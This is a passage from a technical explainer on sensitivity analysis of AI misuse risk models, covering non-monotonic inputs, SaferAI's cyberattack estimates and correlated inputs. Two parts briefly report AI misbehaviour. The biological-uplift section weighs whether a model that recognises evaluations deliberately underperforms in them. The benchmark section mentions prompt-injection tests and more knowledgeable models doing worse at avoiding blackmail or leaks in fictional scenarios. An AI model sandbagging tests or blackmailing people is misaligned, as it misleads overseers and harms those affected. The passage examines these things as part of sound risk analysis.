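All these values assume that someone could learn the input exactly, which may be impossible for the top-ranked input, *h*, the number of deaths per successful attack. No ethical experiment can measure it, and if such attacks have rarely or never happened, there are few or no records to study. The 6.1 lives a year for *h* is therefore an upper limit that no feasible study is likely to approach.

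The analyst can instead estimate the value of a particular study by calculating how much its likely results would improve the decision. For the choice of filter, a second round of 400 test attempts would save roughly 0.5 lives a year, more than half of the 0.9 that perfect knowledge of *s* would save. This assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real misusers. If they do not, more attempts of the same kind would narrow the range without making it more accurate.

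## What goes wrong when risk does not move in one direction with an input?

A rank correlation measures whether the output rises or falls overall as an input increases. If the output rises over one part of the input's range and falls over another, the two movements offset each other. The coefficient can then be close to zero even when the input completely controls the output, or its sign can be wrong over nearly the whole range. The PRCC has the same problem, because it removes the effects of the *other* inputs but doesn't change the shape of this input's effect. This is why it missed the predators' death rate in Marino and colleagues' predator-prey model.

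Deployment risk estimates are prone to this problem because developers add safeguards to more capable models. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability under its safety framework. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company then added deployment safeguards and launched a Trusted Access programme. A model just above the threshold for such a classification may therefore be safer to release than one just below it.

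### A threshold that hides the effect of capability

Suppose capability, *c*, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the risk equals *c*. At 0.5 and above, the developer adds safeguards that cut the risk to a tenth, so the risk equals *c*/10. There are no other inputs and no chance events.

Twenty runs, with *c* evenly spaced from 0.025 to 0.975, are enough to calculate the rank correlation. In the table, *d* is the rank of capability minus the rank of risk.

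| Runs (also rank of capability) | Capability | Risk | Rank of risk | *d* | Total of *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.125 to 0.475 | 0.125 to 0.475 | 13 to 20 | −10 | 800 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.525 to 0.725 | 0.0525 to 0.0725 | 2 to 6 | 9 | 405 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.775 to 0.975 | 0.0775 to 0.0975 | 8 to 12 | 8 | 320 |

The squared differences add up to 1,550, so *ρ* = 1 − 6 × 1,550/7,980 = −0.17.

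A very large sample gives the same answer. With ranks expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, the rank correlation is 12 times the average product of the two ranks, minus 3. The rank of capability is *c* itself. The rank of risk is the share of runs with a lower risk:

- *c*, for *c* below 0.05
- 11*c* − 0.5, for *c* from 0.05 to 0.1
- *c* + 0.5, for *c* from 0.1 to 0.5
- 1.1*c* − 0.5, for *c* above 0.5

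For example, a run with *c* = 0.3 has a higher risk than every run with safeguards, which make up half of the total, and every run with *c* below 0.3, so its rank is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Multiplying each expression by *c* and integrating over its range gives an average product of 0.236, and 12 × 0.236 − 3 = −0.17. The PRCC is also −0.17 because there are no other inputs whose effects need to be removed.

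Risk rises with capability everywhere except at the threshold, and the rank correlation within each half of the range is exactly 1. The overall coefficient is negative because the average risk is 0.25 without safeguards and 0.075 with them. Someone who saw only the overall coefficient would conclude that capability hardly matters and that more of it is slightly safer. A significance test would not reveal the mistake. With 1,000 runs, the p-value would be about 0.0000001, which shows only that the coefficient is not zero.

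The coefficient depends heavily on how strong the safeguards are. If they divide the risk by *k*, where *k* is at least 2, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = −1/2 + 7/(2*k*) − 7/(4*k*²)

The coefficient for capability is 0.81 when safeguards halve the risk, zero when they divide it by about 6.5, and close to −0.5 when they remove nearly all of it, even though capability completely determines the risk in every case. The release multipliers that Anterola and colleagues chose span most of this range. Those for safety filters (0.45 to 0.60) would keep the coefficient above 0.7, while those for vetted access (0.09 or less) would make it −0.2 or lower.

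The coefficient also depends on the sampled range. If the analyst expected a capability between 0.4 and 0.6, every run with safeguards would have a lower risk than every run without them, and the coefficient would be −0.5.

### Test problems with known answers

Helton and Davis compared several ways of detecting influential inputs on problems with known formulas. They used ordinary and rank correlations, along with four tests that look for patterns in a scatterplot without assuming that the output moves in one direction with the input. All four tests divide the input's range into five slices of equal probability. Three check whether the output's mean, median or distribution differs between slices. The fourth also divides the output into five slices and checks whether the points are unevenly spread over the resulting 5 × 5 grid.

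In one monotonic problem, the output grows exponentially with a weighted sum of six inputs. With 100 runs, rank correlation detected all six at the 5% level, but the grid test detected three. Rank correlation does better here because it uses the order of the values, whereas the pattern tests would give the same result if someone shuffled the slices. A regression on all six inputs explained 94% of the variance in the output's ranks, compared with 75% of the variance in its raw values.

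The results reversed on non-monotonic problems. One output was a product of eight V-shaped factors, each falling until its input reaches the middle of its range and then rising. Another was sin *x*₁ + 7 sin² *x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃⁴ sin *x*₁, with each input between −π and π. The table gives p-values for four inputs from these problems.

| Input | Runs | Rank correlation | Median test | Grid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
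| A weaker input in the monotonic problem | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| | 1,000 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| The strongest V-shaped input | 100 | 0.24 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| | 1,000 | 0.97 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| *x*₂ in the sine problem | 100 | 0.84 | <0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| | 1,000 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| *x*₃ in the sine problem | 100 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 | <0.0001 |

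Rank correlation still missed the V-shaped input and *x*₂ with ten times as many model runs, because their true coefficients are zero. The PRCCs for the V-shaped inputs were also essentially zero.

The input *x*₃ is harder to detect because it changes the spread of the output but not its average. Values far from zero magnify the effect of *x*₁, which may be positive or negative. Only the grid test clearly detected the effect of *x*₃. The rank correlation's p-value of 0.02 arose by chance in the sample, since *x*₃ and −*x*₃ always give the same output. An input to a misuse estimate could behave similarly if it strengthened attackers in some runs and defenders in others.

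The median test would also work on the threshold example. With 100 runs, each fifth of the capability range contains 20 runs. From the lowest fifth to the highest, the number of runs with a risk above the overall median would be about 11, 20, 10, 0 and 9. If capability had no effect, we would expect 10 in each fifth. The median test's p-value is around 0.00000004, while rank correlation on the same runs would give about 0.1.

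These tests need no extra runs of the risk model, so an analyst can apply them alongside the PRCC. But they do not show the direction or size of an effect, and with enough runs they will detect trivial effects. A strong pattern with a PRCC near zero is a reason to look at the input more closely.

### Cyberattack estimates that fell with AI

In SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, current AI (as of late 2025) raised the estimated risk in seven and lowered it in two. The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable institutions (OC5 on SaferAI's five-level scale of attackers) and ransomware attacks on large companies by mid-level criminal groups (OC3). The estimates for both scenarios came from simulated experts.

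*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives two reasons that it says worked together. The first is that the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers and slow them down. They applied this argument to espionage generally, but in the ransomware scenario they applied it mainly to the size of the ransom. For espionage, the number of attackers, the number of attacks each made, the probability of success and the damage all fell. The second is that small reductions multiply, so a 10% fall in each of these four would lower the risk by 34%.

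The second reason is that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than the baseline ranges they were shown. If the baseline range has a long upper tail, this can lower the mean even when the expert expects AI to help. Suppose the baseline is the earlier PERT example, with between 5 and 45 groups, a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 15. An expert who thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of 6 to 18, produces a mean of (6 + 48 + 18)/6 = 12. The risk model then records a 20% decrease in the mean, even though the expert raised the most likely number by 20%.

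Friction is a weak explanation for a lasting fall in risk, especially in the espionage scenario. A new tool could hinder attackers, particularly those who trust it too much, but they can stop using it if it makes their attacks less successful. The simulated experts themselves acknowledged that OC5 attackers could limit the friction.

Estimates from the ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized companies, the only one that human experts also assessed, suggest an artefact too. As the hardest task that the AI model could solve became more difficult, the risk implied by the human experts' estimates rose steadily, while the risk implied by the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell. The simulated experts were told that the AI model could also solve every easier task, so extra capability should never have lowered an estimate. Earlier checks described in *A Methodology for Quantitative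 AI Risk Modeling* found that the simulated experts' estimates generally rose with capability, which is compatible with falls between particular levels.

The human estimates are also an imperfect standard. SaferAI's analysts note that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers. The simulated experts may have responded to how relevant a task was to the attack, or judged its difficulty more accurately than SaferAI did in its ranking.

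The two falls look more like artefacts of the estimation than effects of AI. SaferAI could test this by having the same simulated experts estimate the baseline too, so that any tendency to give narrow ranges would affect both sides of the comparison. It could also keep the baseline's relative width and skew and change only the most likely values. If the falls then disappeared, the ranges would be the cause.

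SaferAI's risk models can take a distribution of benchmark scores instead of a single capability level. If an analyst sampled capability this way and the estimated risk fell and then rose as capability increased, capability would get a smaller coefficient, which could lower its place in the sensitivity ranking. This would happen whether or not the fall was real.

### A dip in biological uplift

The evidence on biological weapons shows a similar reversal. Measured uplift rose slightly from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues call the trend non-monotonic, but warn that in trials this small both the rise and the dip could be noise.

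They also suggest that the dip could be an artefact of testing, because a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's safety report, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use even when it did not say so. But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily do badly in it on purpose, and thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the effect on the results was small.

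Other biology results count against deliberate underperformance. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a set of questions about unusual biology, up from 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was also the first of Anthropic's models to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. A model that was hiding its biological ability would probably have done worse on these tests too, although it could have underperformed only on selected tests.

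Anthropic itself mentions a simpler explanation, that the groups in the three trials had different amounts of time. The table lists results for participants with AI access in order of the time allowed.

| AI model | Days allowed | Average protocol score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

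Scores rise and failures fall with every extra day. Three trials are too few to prove that time was the cause, since chance alone would produce this order one time in six. Still, the difference in deadlines is documented, whereas underperformance is only a possibility. Comparing each group with a control group that had the same deadline would remove much of the problem, but only if extra time helped both groups in the same proportion.

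The dip is therefore poor evidence that biological uplift falls as AI models become more capable, and it doesn't show that uplift rises steadily either. Fitting a curve through the three scores would add to the risk model a reversal that may come entirely from the deadlines. It would be safer to give uplift a wide range for each AI model and treat the trial's length as a separate influence on the score.

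### Checking the shape

The simplest check is to plot the output against each input. Marino and colleagues recommend starting with scatterplots, which are still common in published work. *A Comparison of Mechanisms Driving Lesion Outcomes* (2026), for example, used them to confirm that a new model of lung tumours met the PRCC's monotonicity requirement. In the threshold example, a plot would show two rising lines with a drop between them.

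With many inputs, the points may scatter too widely to see a pattern. Dividing the input into ten or twenty slices and plotting the median output in each makes the shape easier to see. A logarithmic scale helps when a few runs have very large outputs. The median can still hide the effect of an input like *x*₃, so the plot should also show the spread within each slice, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

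Another check is the share of variance in the output's ranks that all the ranked inputs explain together. This share was 95% in the misuse model with four inputs, but it is only 3% in the threshold example, even though capability explains all the variation in the output. If a risk model contains no chance events, a low share means the ranked regression has missed something, such as a reversal or a strong interaction. A high share is less informative, because an input with a small effect could still be non-monotonic.

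If the risk model runs quickly, the analyst can test directly whether risk moves in one direction with an input. The analyst takes, say, 50 of the sampled runs, raises that input in small steps in each while holding the others fixed, and records every point where the output falls. Unlike a single one-at-a-time analysis, this test starts from many combinations of the other inputs, so it can reveal an input that raises risk in some circumstances and lowers it in others.

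### Repairing the ranking

Once the analyst knows where the output changes direction, the easiest fix is to split the input's range at that point and calculate a coefficient for each part. In the threshold example, both coefficients are 1. The analyst should also report the change in average risk between the two parts, from 0.25 to 0.075, because the separate coefficients don't measure it. Splitting also leaves fewer runs for calculating each coefficient. If the turning point is not known in advance, the analyst should find it in one sample and calculate the coefficients from another, because a split chosen to fit one sample's noise will exaggerate the pattern.

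Some modellers restrict the input ranges instead. *Insights into pathological mechanisms and interventions revealed by analyzing a mathematical model* (2022), a study of metabolism in the eye's cone cells, narrowed some ranges so that the outputs would be monotonic. This is reasonable for studying how a model behaves within a chosen region, but in a deployment estimate it would exclude values the analyst considers possible, perhaps including the most dangerous ones.

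For a threshold, a better fix is to record whether the safeguards are active as a separate yes-or-no input. The analyst can add this column to the existing runs and recalculate the coefficients. In a large sample of the threshold example, the PRCC for capability changes from −0.17 to 0.90, and the PRCC for safeguards is −0.94. Both signs are now correct because the capability coefficient describes the effect of capability with the safeguards held fixed. But the two inputs have a rank correlation of 0.87, so neither coefficient describes the effect of an input that could change freely on its own.

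If the threshold's position is uncertain, it can be sampled as another input to show how much it matters. Suppose the threshold at which safeguards start is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6. Its PRCC is then 0.18, which correctly shows that adding safeguards later means more risk. But sampling the threshold does not remove the reversal for capability, whose coefficient is still −0.15 without the yes-or-no column.

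In practice, a developer adds safeguards when a test score crosses the threshold, and the score may differ from the true capability. If an AI model with a capability of 0.8 scores only 0.45, the safeguards stay off and the risk is 0.8 instead of 0.08. The maximum risk in the original example was just under 0.5. To include such cases, the analyst needs to make the true capability and the error in the score separate inputs, and use the resulting score to determine whether the safeguards are active.

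## What goes wrong when the inputs depend on one another?

Inputs to a simulation can be correlated because the random draws happened to line up or because the quantities are related in the world. The PRCC removes most of the effect of a chance correlation. A real relationship changes both the risk estimate and what the coefficients mean.

### Accidental and real correlation

If an analyst pairs the values of two inputs at random, the standard deviation of their rank correlation is about 1/√(*n* − 1) for *n* runs, or 0.10 with 100 runs and 0.03 with 1,000. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs, and with 100 runs the most closely correlated pair will typically have a correlation of about 0.24 or −0.24 by chance. According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, correlation between inputs can strongly bias ordinary correlation coefficients. Partial correlation corrects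 for this. In the five fraud draws, it moved the coefficient for the number of attempts from 0 to 0.83.

Accidental correlation fades as the number of runs grows, but a relationship that the analyst built into the draws remains. If the analyst drew two related inputs independently, the sample doesn't reflect their relationship, and neither more runs nor the PRCC can recover it. Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, warned that the validity of a simulation's output depends heavily on how closely the sampled combinations match the true ones. Ignoring real dependence may bias the results of formulas that are supposed to be unbiased.

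### Why independence is a poor default for AI

Most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 workshop report that this assumption is rarely justified, mainly because the capabilities of AI models tend to rise together. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware escape detection.

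Independence is a common assumption because describing how the inputs depend on one another takes a lot of work. A risk model with *k* inputs has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs make 10 pairs. Experts estimated ten inputs for SaferAI's ransomware scenario, so a full description of the dependence would need 45 correlations in addition to the ranges.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) provide a typical example in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*. Their risk score for AI agents multiplies the frequency of attacks by four other factors, such as severity, and divides by the effectiveness of the controls. They treat the multiplied factors as independent, acknowledge that correlation could bias the result, and leave the problem to future work. They also warn against counting overlapping controls twice. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past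 both when the filters fail independently, but 10% do when the same attacks defeat both.

Dependence matters most when a risk model multiplies many steps. In the five-step attack, each step succeeds 46% of the time. Suppose the analyst isn't sure of that figure and thinks each step's success rate is equally likely to be 20% or 72%, which averages 46%. If the five rates are independent, the expected chance of completing the attack is about 2%. If one underlying capability makes all five rates low or all five high, the expected chance is (0.20⁵ + 0.72⁵)/2, or nearly 10%, even though the range for each step is the same.

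### The misuse model with a correlation

The misuse model multiplies attempts per year (*N*), the share that get past safeguards (*s*), uplift (*u*) and deaths per success (*h*). So far all four have been independent. But a more capable AI model may attract more misusers and help each of them more, so suppose that log *N* and log *u* have a correlation of 0.7. Every input keeps its original range.

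The variance of a sum of two correlated quantities includes an extra term, twice their covariance. In base-10 logarithms, the standard deviations are 0.608 for *N* and 0.304 for *u*, and the variance of annual deaths was 1.31. It is now

1.31 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.608 × 0.304 = 1.57

The 90% range for annual deaths widens from 0.004–24 to 0.003–36. The median is still about 0.3, but the mean doubles from 10 to 20 because draws with many attempts now usually have high uplift too. In the earlier deployment example, the AI model also prevented 20 deaths a year. Expected deaths from misuse now narrowly exceed that, at 20.1, so the developer should decide against deployment. A correlation of −0.7 would have lowered the mean to about 5.

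The coefficients, again for a very large sample, change as follows:

| Input | Rank correlation, independent | Rank correlation, correlated | PRCC, independent | PRCC, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| *N* | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| *u* | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| *s* | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

For uplift, the ordinary rank correlation more than doubles while the PRCC falls.

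### Learning an input and changing it

Both figures for uplift are correct, but they measure different things. The rank correlation of 0.56 reflects what someone could infer about annual deaths from knowing *u*. Suppose a study showed that *u* was 0.001, the bottom of its 90% range, instead of the median of 0.0032. The analyst should then also expect fewer attempts, because low uplift tends to go with few attempts. The median for *N* would fall from 100 to 20, and the median number of deaths from 0.32 to 0.02 a year, a sixteenfold drop.

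If the developer instead *makes* *u* equal to 0.001, perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data, and the number of attempts stays the same, the median number of deaths falls only about threefold, to 0.1 a year. The PRCC describes this kind of change, because it compares runs in which *N* has a similar rank and measures whether deaths still rise with *u*.

Doubling the uplift *u* still doubles the deaths, even though its coefficient drops from 0.76 to 0.63. The coefficient drops because uplift now varies less among runs with a similar number of attempts, while the scatter from using ranks is about the same size as before and so obscures more of the effect. The correlation with *N* leaves only 51% of the variance in log *u*.

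An analyst deciding what to study needs the first kind of answer. According to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a paper on composite indices, a variable's importance can be defined as the expected fall in the output's variance from fixing that variable, whatever its correlation with the others. Learning *u* exactly would remove 34% of the variance in log deaths in the correlated model, compared with 7% in the independent one.

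These percentages no longer add up to 100% across the inputs, because *N* and *u* carry some of the same information. Together they explain 44% of the variance in the ranks of annual deaths. Only *N* can explain 12 points of this and only *u* can explain 3, but either could explain the other 29. The PRCC counts those 29 points for neither input, while the ordinary rank correlation counts them for both, so its squared coefficients for all four inputs now add up to 1.24.

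Correlation between inputs makes the PRCC risky for screening out unimportant ones. If the correlation between log *N* and log *u* were 0.99, each would have an ordinary rank correlation of nearly 0.7 with deaths, but their PRCCs would be only 0.29 and 0.16. An analyst who dropped every input with a PRCC below 0.3 would discard both, which together account for almost half of the variance.

Published advice conflicts on whether to use partial correlation when inputs depend on one another. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) recommends it over standardised regression coefficients when inputs are highly correlated, because it excludes the influence of the other inputs. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, reject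 it as a measure of importance because it measures how linear a relationship is and does not divide the variance among the inputs. Partial correlation is therefore suitable for isolating one input's effect but not for dividing up the uncertainty.

The PRCC does have an advantage when correlation between inputs hides the direction of an effect. Suppose *N* is independent again, but developers put stronger safeguards on AI models that give more uplift, so that log *s* and log *u* have a correlation of −0.5. The ordinary rank correlation between *s* and deaths is then −0.03, which wrongly implies that leakier safeguards are very slightly safer. AI models with leakier safeguards tend to give attackers less uplift, and the two effects roughly cancel. The PRCC is 0.36, which has the correct sign.

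However, changing one input alone may be impossible. If misusers choose an AI model because of its uplift, reducing the uplift will also reduce the number of attempts, and the sixteenfold drop is a better prediction than the threefold one. In that case, the PRCC leaves out the part of the effect that passes through *N*. If general publicity about a capable AI model attracts misusers instead, removing the dangerous knowledge may not deter them at all. A correlation of 0.7 fits both explanations, so the analyst has to use other evidence to choose between them.

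### Do test scores move together?

If capabilities rise together, AI models that do well on one benchmark should do well on others. The evidence for this is mixed and depends on what the benchmarks measure.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluated up to 22 AI models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The researchers also combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, into a single measure.

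The safety benchmarks were only weakly related, with a median rank correlation of 0.22 between them. A model near the top on AgentHarm could rank near the bottom on R-Judge. Wang and colleagues do not treat this as a defect, since the benchmarks test different behaviour. An analyst therefore can't assume that two inputs are strongly correlated merely because both come from "safety" tests.

Some scores followed general knowledge much more closely:

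| Score | Rank correlation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | MMLU |
| R-Judge, share of safe records recognised as safe | 0.16 | MMLU |
| Success at simulated retail service tasks | 0.60 | Knowledge measure |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | Knowledge measure |

The first two rows come from the same benchmark, so even the choice of scoring rule affects the correlation. The last row is more worrying because it suggests that more knowledgeable models behaved worse in those scenarios. A risk analyst who treated capability and bad behaviour as independent would underestimate how often they occur together.

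Using one test to estimate two inputs can also make them dependent. The AgentHarm score measures how much of the harmful task was completed, without separating refusal from failure. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. It may have refused often or tried and failed. If an analyst uses this score to estimate both how well the safeguards work and how much help a misuser would get, any error in the score affects both inputs.

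Correlations from a few AI models are also unreliable. In an early set of seven models, the share of safe R-Judge records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of −0.64 with its AgentHarm safety score, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. Even with 18 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.88. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer are not independent.

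These figures are also hard to use directly because they describe how scores vary across AI models, whereas a deployment estimate is usually about one AI model whose scores the developer already has. For that model, the relevant correlation is between the errors in the estimates of its attempts and its uplift. Much of the dependence caused by uncertain capability disappears if the tests measure the model's capability well, but it stays strong if they leave the capability in doubt.

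### Errors that experts share

Inputs can also depend on one another because the same people estimated them. An expert who overrates AI might set the number of attempts, the uplift and the deaths per success each at twice the correct value. The estimated deaths would then be eight times too high, even though no single answer looked extreme.

SaferAI partly allows for dependence between inputs by using a single expert's distributions in each run. This makes the inputs correlated in the pooled sample even if every expert considers them independent. Suppose one of two experts gives higher values than the other for both log *N* and log *u*, by two standard deviations of their own distributions. Pooling their draws equally produces a correlation of 0.5 between the two inputs. An analyst who calculates PRCCs on this sample is therefore working with dependent inputs, even if no one specified a correlation.

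This dependence matters when the analyst learns about an input, but not when someone changes it. If a trial shows that an expert greatly overestimated uplift, the analyst has reason to distrust the same expert's figure for attempts, but reducing the uplift would not change the expert's bias.

Picking one expert at a time does not help when all the experts make the same mistake. Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they are independent. If nine experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 1.8 independent experts. SaferAI's simulated experts are likely to do worse, because they were all copies of one AI model. Jackson and colleagues point out that such experts' estimates reflect their training data. They also call the method circular, because the AI models that supply the estimates have the same kind of architecture as the ones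 being assessed.

### Sampling inputs with a chosen correlation

If the analyst has a figure for the correlation, Iman and Conover's method can add it to the sample by changing only which values occur in the same run. For a rank correlation of 0.7 between *N* and *u*, the steps are:

1. Give every run a random score for *N* and another for *u*, using the numbers 1 to *n* once each.
2. Replace the score for *u* with a mixture: 0.7 times the score for *N* plus 0.714 times the score for *u*. The second weight is √(1 − 0.7²).
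3. Arrange the sampled values of each input in the same order as its scores.

Five runs show the procedure, although real samples would be much larger.

| Run | *N* | Score for *N* | Score for *u* | Mixed score | Rank of mixed score | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 2.13 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 48 | 2 | 5 | 4.97 | 4 | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 3 | 0.0032 |
| 4 | 210 | 4 | 1 | 3.51 | 2 | 0.0022 |
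| 5 | 600 | 5 | 4 | 6.36 | 5 | 0.0078 |

The two original sets of scores have a correlation of exactly zero. After the rearrangement, *N* and *u* have a rank correlation of 0.6, which is below the target of 0.7 because converting the mixed scores to ranks loses some information.

For more than two inputs, the analyst writes the desired correlations as a matrix *C* and factors it into *C* = *PP*′, where *P* has only zeros above its diagonal. The rows of *P* give the weights for the mixtures. Iman and Conover also correct for any accidental correlation in the original scores. With a target correlation of 0.75, their method produced an average correlation of 0.72 over 100 tests with 15 runs each, and 0.74 with 100 runs each.

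In samples of 100 runs, the correlations between inputs that should be unrelated had a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.10 for random pairing. Iman and Conover then applied the method to a model of a nuclear waste repository in which the time before groundwater reaches the waste depends on the properties of the surrounding rock. The model had 15 inputs, which form 105 pairs, and every correlation was within 0.036 of its target.

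For decades, analysts relied on such simulations to justify the method. Mainik (2015) then proved in *Risk aggregation with empirical margins* that, under certain conditions, the distribution of a sum of inputs approaches the correct distribution as the sample grows. The proof extends to any output that never falls when an input rises, such as the product in the misuse model. Mainik also notes that analysts often set the dependence by expert judgment, because data on several inputs at once are rare.

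A single correlation does not fully describe how two inputs are related. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. Different copulas can have nearly the same rank correlation but differ in how often extreme values occur together. With the correlation of 0.7 used here, which implies a Gaussian copula, a draw in the top 1% for attempts has a 27% chance of also being in the top 1% for uplift. With a Gumbel copula of similar overall strength, the chance is 58%. The mean number of deaths depends mostly on such extreme draws, so the choice of copula could matter as much as the correlation.

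### Modelling the common cause

Instead of specifying a correlation, the analyst can add the quantity that causes it. In the misuse model, this would be the AI model's capability, *c*. The analyst draws *c* from a standard normal distribution and calculates

log *N* = mean of log *N* + σ_N(√0.7 *c* + √0.3 *e*₁)

log *u* = mean of log *u* + σ_u(√0.7 *c* + √0.3 *e*₂)

where σ_N and σ_u are the original standard deviations, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent standard normal draws for everything else that affects *N* and *u*. This gives the same correlation of 0.7 and the same distribution of deaths, but now the five quantities that the analyst samples are independent.

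| Sampled input | Share of variance in log deaths | PRCC |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per success | 53% | 0.95 |
| Capability | 37% | 0.93 |
| Other influences on attempts | 7% | 0.74 |
| Other influences on uplift | 2% | 0.48 |
| Share past safeguards | 1% | 0.37 |

The shares add up to 100% again, and the table gives the analyst a more useful target for research, because developers can at least partly measure capability before release but can hardly measure how many people will attempt misuse. However, capability's share depends on the assumption that capability affects *N* and *u* equally strongly. Other splits of its effect also produce a correlation of 0.7, and they give capability a share of anywhere from 34% to 43%.

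A Bayesian network extends this idea to many causes. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each quantity given its causes. An analyst who thinks that uplift itself attracts misusers would draw an arrow from *u* to *N*. The analyst can then use the network to calculate separately the consequences of learning *u* and of changing it. When someone sets *u* deliberately, its usual causes no longer determine it, so its value provides no evidence about them. Jackson and colleagues add that such networks can incorporate new test results and incident reports as they arrive.

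They also note that the number of distributions grows exponentially with the number of causes. A quantity with five causes, each of which can be low, medium or high, needs 3⁵ = 243 distributions, and experts would have to supply most of these from very little data. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders changing their methods in response to each other.

### Ranking dependent inputs as a group

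The analyst can also treat *N* and *u* as one group, which avoids dividing their shared variance between them. The group accounts for 46% of the variance in log deaths, compared with 53% for *h* and 1% for *s*. These shares are valid because the group is independent of the other two inputs. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) describes a similar total for regression, where the importance of a block of correlated variables equals the share of variance the block explains.

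With grouping, the ranking no longer shows which member of the group matters. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) also notes that grouping requires several groups that are independent of one another. If capability also affected the safeguards and the deaths per success, all four inputs would belong to one group with a share of 100%, and the analyst would learn nothing from the result. Two alternatives keep the inputs separate. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) calculates each index twice, with and without the influence that comes through correlation. Shapley effects divide the shared part among the inputs.

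### Is the extra detail worth it?

Jackson and colleagues give the main argument against modelling dependence, which is that every correlation is another uncertain number, and its uncertainty may defeat the purpose of adding it. They see this as a strong practical reason to use fewer inputs.

Experts may also supply correlations that cannot all be true. If *A* and *B* have a correlation of 0.9, and so do *B* and *C*, then *A* and *C* must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so experts can easily create such contradictions without noticing. Making the inputs depend on a shared capability input avoids this problem and requires only ten numbers, one for how strongly capability affects each input. However, it leaves out any dependence that has another cause.

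Leaving a correlation out of the risk model sets it to zero. For inputs that depend on the same AI model's capability, zero is often less plausible than 0.5, so simplicity doesn't justify assuming independence by default. An analyst who can't defend 45 separate correlations can still test the few pairs of inputs that have wide ranges and an obvious common cause. Pairs with narrow ranges have little effect on the total variance.

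Sampling the uncertain correlation and ranking it by PRCC like any other input would not detect its effect. A higher correlation between *N* and *u* produces more very low death tolls as well as more very high ones, and leaves the median unchanged. The correlation's PRCC would be zero, for the same reason that rank correlation missed the input that changed only the spread in the sine problem.

A better test is to fix the correlation at several values and repeat the whole analysis at each. In the misuse model, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the PRCC for uplift from 0.76 to 0.44 but never changes the ranking of the four inputs. The expected number of deaths rises from 10 a year to nearly 25.

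## Which other sensitivity measures can fill the gaps?

The PRCC doesn't divide the uncertainty among the inputs. It also misses effects that reverse direction, leaves out variance that correlated inputs share, and doesn't account for the size of the harm. Each of the measures below fills at least one of these gaps. Most need more runs, and most don't show whether an input raises or lowers the harm, so they supplement the PRCC rather than replace it.

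### Standardised rank regression

The cheapest addition needs no new runs. The analyst ranks every column as before, but fits a single regression that predicts the rank of the output from the ranks of all the inputs together:

*r̂*ᵧ = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

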